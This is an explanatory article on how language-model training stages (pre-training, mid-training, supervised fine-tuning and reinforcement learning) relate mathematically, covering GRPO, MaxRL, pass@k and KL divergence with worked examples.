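# Reinforcement learning applied directly to base models, and how pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning merge

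## Training stages, policies and rewards

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, the system draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train these models in stages. The model first learns to predict a large body of text, mostly from the web, and then learns to predict example answers to requests. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Since early 2025, several developers have skipped the example answers and applied RL directly to a model that had only learned to predict text.

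RL's basic terms are older than language models. An agent in some *state* takes an *action*, and its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to language models in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Choosing a token leads to exactly one new state, the old text with that token added, whereas in robotics the same action can lead to different states, for example if a wheel skids. The process stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches its length limit. One complete response sampled this way is a *rollout*.

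### Where each stage gets its data

In *pre-training*, the data are web pages, books and code that people wrote for their own purposes. At every position in this corpus, the model receives the text so far, $y_{<t}$, and the signal is the next token the writer wrote, $y_t$. Training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability and $\theta$ are its weights.

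*Mid-training* keeps this loss but changes the text. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers move from general web pages to a better-quality mixture with more code, science and worked reasoning, while lowering the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to nearly zero. The working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) also includes instruction-formatted data (requests followed by answers) mixed with general text. The term is new and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports hearsay that it came from an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for training a model that already follows instructions on its own filtered solutions to school maths questions, which many people would call fine-tuning.

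*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses the same loss to train the model to predict a response given a prompt. A person or a stronger model writes the responses as examples of good answers.

In *reinforcement learning*, the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring, and the model writes the responses. The score is usually a single number for the whole rollout. For many tasks it has to come from a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like the answer. For others a simple check is enough, and the reward is called *verifiable*. Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, from a course on post-training, gives an example of each. Scoring an explanation of opportunity cost takes judgement about clarity and completeness, while an answer for the sum of all primes below 20 can be checked against the correct value, 77. Lambert adds that real training runs now mix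 the two kinds of reward.

A *base model* is a model that has gone through pre-training, and today usually mid-training as well, but not SFT or RL. It may therefore have been trained on many questions paired with answers.

### Behaviour cloning

*Behaviour cloning* means learning a policy by predicting what a demonstrator did, without any reward. The classic case is the network in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988), which was trained on simulated road images and steered a converted van. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from about five minutes of a person's driving. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and its target output was the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, the network would never see how to get back there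 after drifting off, so Pomerleau shifted each image sideways in software to make 14 extra views with corrected steering directions. SFT is behaviour cloning with the text so far as the input and the next token as the target. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also notes this similarity. Pre-training has the same form, but its demonstrators are people who wrote web pages, hardly any of whom were answering a user's request.

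Training is *on-policy* when the model learns from samples generated by its current version and *off-policy* when something else produced them. Behaviour cloning is off-policy, since the demonstrator chose the actions. RL on language models is on-policy in principle, but not always strictly so in practice. Lambert describes systems in which some machines generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights, so the model learns from rollouts produced by a slightly older version of itself. Other methods fall between the two, such as rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a developer samples answers from the SFT model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with the ordinary supervised loss. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a single gradient formula to cover SFT, RL and these intermediate methods, and compares them in a table by where the samples come from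 and how much weight each one gets.

### The order that InstructGPT made standard

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions, set the usual order. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
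2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model responses each. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, so that the gap between two responses' scores gives the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other.
3. The researchers ran RL on about 31,000 prompts with no human answers attached, using the reward model's score as the reward.

In the third step they also penalized the model for moving away from the SFT model. For each token, they subtracted from the reward an amount proportional to $\log(\pi^{\text{RL}}/\pi^{\text{SFT}})$, where $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the SFT model give to that token. The average of this log ratio over the model's own samples is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the subtracted amount is called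 a *KL penalty*. The penalty mattered because a reward model is only reliable on text that resembles its training data.

In this recipe, RL started from the SFT model, the reward model was built from it, most of the ranked responses came from supervised models, and the KL penalty kept the final model close to the SFT model. Dropping SFT would have meant redesigning the rest of the recipe.

SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and RL took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at $10^{15}$ operations per second.) OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since training with under 2% of the compute and data used in pre-training can add little to what the model learned there. This argument is plausible but still disputed,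 and the small amount of compute and data is indirect evidence about what the model learned.

Even this recipe did not fully separate the stages. RL made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pre-training updates into the RL phase, which reversed most of the decline. They call the model trained with this mix InstructGPT.

### Why demonstrations came first

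A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. It responded with three more story assignments, as though the request were one item in a list. They chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior but did not select among outputs. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting text that fits the pattern of some random web page.

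This behavior is a nuisance for users, but it almost prevents RL from working, because RL can only make more likely what the model already does some of the time. If the prompt asks for a story and nearly every rollout is a list of story assignments, there is almost nothing to reward. Fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations first makes the model tend to answer the prompt, and some of those answers are good enough to reinforce.

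Some base models need that push more than others. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 competition maths questions and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often when given only the question. The DeepSeek and Llama models answered more often when the question was wrapped in a template, a fixed text that presents it as a conversation with an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks with no template and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 models' pre-training text contained questions joined to their answers, which would make these base models "SFT-like" from the start. This is a hypothesis, since the data is undisclosed, but the scores are hard to explain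 otherwise.

### How a reward becomes an update

Much of the work on RL from base models uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced. Like other methods of its family, it weights each rollout by its *advantage*, which is how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, the one behind InstructGPT), gets its baseline from a value model, a further network, often as large as the policy, that predicts the reward to come. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward:

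$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model tries a maths problem four times and only the first attempt is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollout and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. A false step in the correct solution therefore gets the same advantage of 1.73 as the later step that corrects it. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move any token's probability. The original version of the algorithm also adds a KL penalty, which many developers drop when the reward is verifiable.

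Liu and colleagues object to two divisions. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. The full objective also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than in a short one, and the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Their variant removes both divisions, which would leave advantages of 0.75 and $-0.25$ in the example.

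If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to learning. Lambert reports that some developers throw such groups away and sample replacements, and that many preselect prompts that the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time.

Shao and colleagues started from an SFT model and sampled 64 rollouts per question. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, about 94% of groups that size contain no success, compared with almost none if it solves the problem once in ten tries. SFT on demonstrations, better pre-training data and easier questions can all raise the success rate, so that less computation is wasted on groups that provide no training signal. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of RL on a range of open base models, similarly concluded that training fails unless the difficulty of the questions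 suits what the base model can already find by exploring.

### Counting success over many attempts

The measure *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries therefore looks poor on a test that allows one try, where it scores 10%, but it scores about 97% when allowed 32.

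In practice $p$ is unknown, and putting an estimate into that formula gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore sample a larger number $n$ of answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible $k$-answer subsets that contain at least one correct answer. They average this over all problems. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. On one problem shown in the paper, its success rate was 0.005 per sample, so 100 samples would include a correct answer about 39% of the time.

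When $k$ equals the group size, pass@k is also the probability that a GRPO group contains at least one success. Liu and colleagues therefore measured pass@8 on base models before any RL. Every model they tested answered some of the questions correctly.

Pass@k can also help judge what RL did. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large $k$, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, which is called *sharpening*. If both rise, the trained model solves problems that the base model missed even with many tries, which is called *expansion*.

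### Skipping a stage

By 2025 base models had improved enough for RL to work on them directly. Lambert cites several sources for the view that RL for reasoning became workable only with models from about 2024 onwards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained by applying RL to a base model without SFT, and others soon copied the approach. Many papers call this "zero RL", though *direct RL* is a plainer name.

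Direct RL raises the practical question of whether a developer still needs the SFT stage if the base model is good enough. The answer depends partly on the base model's training data, since a corpus full of worked solutions may already have taught the model what SFT would. Pre-training, mid-training and SFT all clone behaviour, and RL also works by raising and lowering the probabilities of tokens, so a more basic question is whether these are different kinds of learning or one kind with different data and weightings.

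## Theory: imitation and reinforcement as one update

The gradients for supervised training and RL differ only in where the samples come from and how much weight each sample gets. Proving this takes one step of calculus.

### Two gradients side by side

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. SFT raises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, and its gradient is

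$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrator}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

RL raises the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, so the gradient is $\sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. No computer can add this up over every possible response. But the chain rule gives $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and this substitution turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples:

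$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Subtracting a baseline from the reward to get an advantage leaves the estimator's average unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response. This holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes $\nabla \log \pi$ average to zero over the model's own samples.

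If the samples come from the demonstrator instead of the model and every advantage is 1, the RL gradient becomes the SFT gradient. Shao and colleagues list SFT this way in their table of methods, with a gradient coefficient "always set to 1", and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) gives the same reading for demonstrations written by a teacher model. Pre-training is also a case of this update, with an empty prompt and a web page as the response.

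Both substitutions are necessary. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that the expected gradient is zero if the samples still come from the model and every advantage is 1. Training a model on everything it writes therefore pushes it in no particular direction on average and only adds noise. The information that gives the update a direction has to come from either the demonstrator's choice of response or the reward.

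### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from three scores called logits, which training changes. The derivative of C's log-probability with respect to C's logit is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. With respect to each other logit, the derivative is minus that answer's probability, so it is $-0.6$ for A and $-0.3$ for B.

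If a demonstrator wrote C, SFT's gradient on the logits of A, B and C is therefore

$$(-0.6,\; -0.3,\; +0.9).$$

If there is no demonstration and C is the only answer that earns a reward, REINFORCE has to wait until the model samples C. That happens once in ten tries, and the update is then exactly the one above. On the other nine tries the reward is 0 and nothing changes. The average is

$$(-0.06,\; -0.03,\; +0.09),$$

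which is the same direction at a tenth of the size. The ratio between the two is always the model's probability of C. At a probability of 0.001, REINFORCE's expected update would be a thousand times smaller than SFT's, which puts a number on the usual reason for starting with demonstrations.

A baseline changes the update from each sample but not the average update. With a baseline of 0.1, sampling A gives an update of $(-0.04, +0.03, +0.01)$, so one failed attempt at A makes B, which is also wrong, a little more likely.

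### Reading SFT as RL with a weight of 1/probability

The factor of ten in the example has led several researchers to describe SFT as RL with a lopsided reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient as if the model had generated the samples itself. With $r^*(y)$ for a reward that only the demonstration earns, it becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{r^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

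The reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. Each sample's weight is one over its probability. In the example, the model would produce C one time in ten, so C gets a weight of 10 to make up for how rarely it is sampled.

Wu and colleagues argue that SFT tends to generalize worse than RL because this weight grows without limit as the probability falls. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability of that token, which cancels the weight. In their experiments, models trained with DFT scored well above those trained with plain SFT on maths. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) repeat the derivation in *GFT* and call the weight's unbounded growth "gradient explosion".

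The derivation is correct, but the explosion comes from the way of writing the formula.

The model's small chance of producing the demonstration always multiplies the weight. *InfoSFT* (2026) shows that the product is exactly 1 for every demonstration under SFT, and equals the demonstration's own probability under DFT. No entry of SFT's gradient on a single token's logits can exceed 1 in size, however unlikely the token was. The complaint is still partly right. The entry for the demonstrated token is one minus its probability, so SFT's gradient is largest on the tokens the model gives the lowest probability. Whether that is good depends on whether those tokens carry new knowledge or noise.

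*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same comparison with RL but proposes nearly the opposite correction. The correction targets SFT's use of the same coefficient for questions the model has mastered and questions it cannot solve. Subtracting the model's success rate as a baseline leaves a weight of one minus that rate. For answer C in the example, this weight is 0.9 and DFT's is 0.1, and the identity between SFT and RL doesn't establish which correction is better.

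Removing the weight also changes what the model learns. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, if each step of DFT runs to its optimum, the new distribution is proportional to the data's probabilities times the model's previous ones. Suppose the demonstrations continue some text with one word 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model starts at 50–50. SFT settles at 60–40. DFT goes to 60–40, then 69–31, then 77–23, and in the limit always picks the first word. DFT therefore has a different objective from SFT, one that favors whatever is already common.

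### Dividing by the success rate

A developer can also enlarge RL's step instead of shrinking SFT's to match it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes a method of this kind, MaxRL, for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. If $p$ is the model's success rate on a question, ordinary RL maximizes $p$. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT and pre-training, would maximize $\log p$, whose gradient is $\nabla p / p$. In the example, $p$ is 0.1, and dividing RL's gradient, $(-0.06, -0.03, +0.09)$, by 0.1 gives SFT's gradient.

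The logarithm also has a series expansion with a direct meaning:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Maximum likelihood therefore optimizes pass@k for every $k$ at once, with less weight on larger $k$, whereas ordinary RL optimizes only the first term, pass@1.

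In practice, this takes only a small change to REINFORCE, which samples $N$ rollouts, adds up the gradients of the correct ones and divides by $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of correct ones, $K$, and skips the question if there are none. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the expected result is the series above cut off after $N$ terms. With 16 rollouts in the example, the chance of at least one C is 81%, so the expected update is 81% of SFT's. With one rollout it is 10%, the same as REINFORCE's. More rollouts bring MaxRL's expected update closer to that of maximum likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE they only make the estimate of the same gradient less noisy.

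The usual implementation also subtracts the average reward. For four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, MaxRL then divides by the mean of 0.25, which gives advantages of 3 and $-1$. GRPO gives 1.73 and $-0.58$ for the same rewards.

Each of these objectives amounts to a different weight on $\nabla p$, and the weight depends only on the success rate. The formulas that Tajwar and colleagues derive give these values:

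| Objective | Weight | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, first 16 terms | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO gives extra weight to very easy questions, and Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this contributes to sharpening when a dataset contains many such questions. Liu and colleagues had also objected to this weighting.

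They tested the theory on image classification, where the exact likelihood gradient can be computed, by training a network on ImageNet with a reward of 1 for the right label. With enough rollouts, MaxRL closely tracked ordinary supervised training, while REINFORCE hardly improved on its low initial success rate. They also applied MaxRL directly to two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, using about 50,000 maths prompts with 16 rollouts each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks and improved pass@k over the base model in seven of eight comparisons, whereas GRPO reduced it at large $k$. The image experiment is better evidence for the mathematics because it compares MaxRL with the quantity it is supposed to approximate.

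### Training on one's own correct answers

Tajwar and colleagues also prove that $\nabla \log p$ equals the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's correct responses alone. This is the SFT gradient with those responses as the demonstrations. Developers had been training models this way for years, usually without calling it RL.

An early case is *STaR*, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for each question in a dataset. They kept the responses with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the new model. On a test of commonsense questions, the result scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. Zelikman and colleagues noted the link to RL, where a policy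 gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise also discards every wrong response.

The rule for keeping answers determines which RL objective the filter matches. If a developer samples 16 answers to each question and keeps all the correct ones, a question with eight correct answers counts eight times as much as a question with one, as in REINFORCE. If the developer instead keeps one randomly chosen correct answer per question, each solved question counts once, and the expected first update is the same as MaxRL's.

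The match is exact only for that first update, because afterwards the model has changed but the answers still come from its older version. STaR also differs from the policy gradient in taking the most likely response instead of a random sample, and in making many updates on the same batch. For questions the model got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues also showed it the correct answer, let it construct reasoning to fit, and then trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. Because the model could see the answer when it wrote them, these responses are closer to a teacher's demonstrations. *RL-STaR* (2024), a theoretical analysis of the method, warns that STaR's training dynamics differ fundamentally from those of policy-gradient methods, so the standard convergence guarantees do not carry over.

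Filtering discards the wrong answers, which RL with a baseline would use. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains the tradeoff. A loss that pushes down the log-probability of old wrong answers has no lower bound, because a log-probability can fall without limit, and training can collapse. Without the wrong answers, the loss has a minimum, but the model stays close to whatever generated the data, so it can improve only so far before it needs fresh samples.

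People can also act as the filter, even without intending to. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) consider people who publish the chatbot answers that worked for them and discard the rest, so that the next model trains on a web that contains the published answers. They prove that fine-tuning on a model's valid answers follows the same direction as REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward, and that answers from earlier models enter as extra terms with importance weights, which correct for the difference between the old model and the new one. In a simulation with Qwen3 4B and a program that checked plans, five rounds nearly tripled the number of solved tasks in two planning domains and raised it fivefold in a third. On this account, some of what developers call pre-training is already a slow form of RL, with a reward that nobody specified.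 The simulation shows that the mechanism works with a reliable checker, but its strength on the real web, where people publish answers for many reasons, is unknown.

### One loss for every stage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, a paper from October 2026 that shares several authors with MaxRL, extend the argument to the whole of training. Every example becomes a sequence of tokens $z$ with a list of weights $w$, one per token, and the loss is

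$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{(z,w)} \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \log \pi_\theta(z_\ell \mid z_{<\ell}),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch that are not part of a prompt. The stages differ only in what fills the sequence and the weights:

| Stage | Prompt | Text to imitate | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | none | general corpus | 1 on every token |
| Mid-training | none | selected corpus | 1 on every token |
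| SFT | instructions | demonstrations | 0 on the prompt, 1 on the response |
| RL | questions with a checkable answer | the model's own correct responses | 0 on the prompt and on wrong responses, 1 divided by the measured success rate on correct ones |

If one of four rollouts is correct, the measured success rate is 0.25 and that response gets a weight of 4. If all four are correct, each gets a weight of 1. The total is 4 in both cases, so the hard question counts as much as the easy one before any adjustment for response length. If none is correct, the question contributes nothing. Using a finite number of rollouts therefore only reduces the influence of questions that the model rarely solves, without changing the text it learns to imitate.

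At any moment, training draws from a mixture of these sources. Conventional training is the special case that puts all the weight on one source, then switches to the next. The loss does not require this switch, and Song and colleagues report gains from letting the stages overlap.

Their claim covers only "suitable" RL objectives. MaxRL fits exactly, and REINFORCE fits if each question is weighted in proportion to its success rate. An extension called TailRL handles rewards between 0 and 1 by averaging over every possible pass mark. The expected gradient of an idealized GRPO also fits, but Song and colleagues say that actual PPO and GRPO may not, because they use clipping, KL penalties and estimated advantages. The likelihood loss can be computed on correct rollouts from any model, but its gradient matches the current model's RL gradient only when the current model generated them. When Song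 and colleagues inspected their own system, the newest available rollouts came from models 12 to 44 updates old. Training on those rollouts is still likelihood fitting, but it fits the current model to an older model's correct answers.

Huang and colleagues arrive at much the same table by asking what distribution each method trains the model to match. They separate methods with a fixed target from those whose target depends on the model. A web corpus stays the same while a model trains on it. In RL, the target is the set of correct answers that the model tends to write, which changes with every update. Their table also includes on-policy distillation, which Song and colleagues' loss does not cover. In this method, a teacher model scores the student's own responses. It minimizes the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, whereas every likelihood method uses the reverse direction,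 from the target to the model.

### Other routes to the same connection

Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considers how to learn from an expert whose reward can't be observed. Minimizing the KL divergence from the expert's distribution over whole responses to the model's gives the SFT loss. This assumes the expert behaves well enough to be worth matching, which is reasonable for paid contractors but much less so for the web at large.

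*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows instead that SFT on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) writes out the proof. It uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, where $u$ is the ratio between the model's probability of a response and that of the policy that generated the data. The two sides are equal only at $u = 1$, so the bound is tight when the model is close to that policy and loosens as training moves it away. In the example with three answers, if the data is filtered from the starting model, the bound and the true success rate both start at 0.1. Once training has raised the probability of C to 0.9, the true success rate is also 0.9, but the bound is only $0.1 \times (1 + \log 9) \approx 0.32$.

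The proof assumes that the source of the data could have produced any response the model can, which is never true of human demonstrations. If rewards are never negative, the bound still holds without this assumption, and correct answers missing from the data only make it looser. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the data as the model changes. Zhu and colleagues show that DFT also gives a tighter bound at each step, but that its weights concentrate on responses that are already likely under the model. They add a KL penalty to stop the resulting drift.

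In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) define a combined objective as the expected reward minus $\mu$ times the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model. Its gradient is the RL gradient plus $\mu$ times the SFT gradient. They write SFT, PPO, GRPO and several other methods as one formula with four parts: a mask that blocks unsafe updates, a probability in the denominator, an advantage, and the gradient of the model's probability. In this notation, REINFORCE has the same $1/\pi_\theta$ factor as SFT, which is another reason not to treat it as a defect specific to SFT.

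This derivation assumes more than the others, because SFT appears in the gradient only after Lv and colleagues add closeness to the demonstrator to the objective. They conclude that the two signals can share a loss "without intrinsic conflict", but any two objectives can share a loss, even when their gradients conflict. Suppose we change the example slightly, so that B is also correct but the demonstrator wrote C. SFT's gradient is still $(-0.6, -0.3, +0.9)$, while RL's is now $(-0.24, +0.18, +0.06)$. SFT makes the correct answer B less likely and RL makes it more likely, and at $\mu = 0.6$ these effects cancel exactly.

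### What the common form leaves open

The derivations prove that the stages do not need different learning rules, which removes one argument for keeping them apart. A single program with a single loss can run all of them, and the remaining choices are which text to train on, in what proportions and with what weights.

Imitation and RL can still produce different models, just as pre-training on French and pre-training on Chinese do with the same loss. The identity also describes only a single update from a given set of weights. For the next update, SFT returns to the same demonstrations while RL samples new responses from the changed model, so the two models can become very different over thousands of updates.

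Developers who train a reward model on human preferences and then run RL tend to get better results than those who fit a policy directly to the same data. Theory alone might suggest that the two-step method has no advantage, because the reward model can contain no more information than the preference data, and sampling from the policy adds none. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations and found most support for one based on the gap between generating and verifying. For many tasks, a rule for recognizing a good answer is simpler than a rule for writing one, so a model can learn the first rule from less data. RL then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule of this kind, a much smaller set than direct fitting has to consider.

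## Theory: where imitation and reinforcement differ

Imitation and RL use the same update rule, but they aim at different distributions of answers and train on text from different sources. Unlike imitation, RL can also learn from failed attempts, but it depends much more on what the starting model can already do.

### The target

Suppose again that the model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that B and C are both correct. If the demonstrator always writes C, SFT pulls the model towards C alone, and the model loses B. If the developer instead samples many answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model until it reproduces their proportions, it ends with probabilities of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for B and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for C. This removes the wrong answer and keeps the model's original 3:1 ratio of B to C.

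Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their ideal RL update raises the expected reward while penalizing distance from the current model. It multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so the ratio of B to C stays at 3 to 1.

Real training departs from this ideal because the expected reward is the same at 100–0 as at 75–25, so the reward doesn't preserve the mix. B gains faster than C only because it started higher. If training follows the exact gradient on the three logits, B's share of the correct answers grows from 75% to 89% when the success rate reaches 90%, and to 96% when it reaches 99%. MaxRL follows the same path on a single question because it changes only the size of the steps.

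Sampling noise adds to this. Even when a model trains on everything it writes, so that the average update is zero, a batch may contain too few Cs by chance, and training on it makes the model less likely to write C in the next batch. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, the variety of answers falls on average. SFT does not drift this way, because its demonstrations stay the same.

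### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. With $p$ for the target and $q$ for the model,

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Pre-training and SFT minimize the forward KL divergence, which averages over what the target produces. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data, so the model has to cover everything, even if that means putting some probability on poor answers. The reverse KL divergence averages over what the model produces. It heavily penalizes the model for giving answers that the target almost never gives, but only lightly for leaving out a good answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the usual names for these tendencies, "mass-covering"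 for forward and "mode-seeking" for reverse.

If a model can match the target exactly, both directions have the same minimum, so the choice matters only for models that fall short. Suppose the target gives A 1% and B and C 49.5% each, and compare two imperfect models:

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

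The forward direction favors the model that spreads its answers, even though a third of them are A, while the reverse direction favors the model that has almost dropped C.

RL with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse KL divergence. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, a little algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \text{constant}, \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

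The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose C earns a reward of 1, A and B earn 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. C's probability is multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.739. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.37 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.45 for C. With this penalty, even a perfectly optimized model is wrong more than half the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, C would get over 99.9%.

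Huang and colleagues nevertheless list RL under forward KL, with the current model's own correct answers as the target. Both descriptions are correct because the targets differ: $\pi^*$ is fixed by the base model and the reward.

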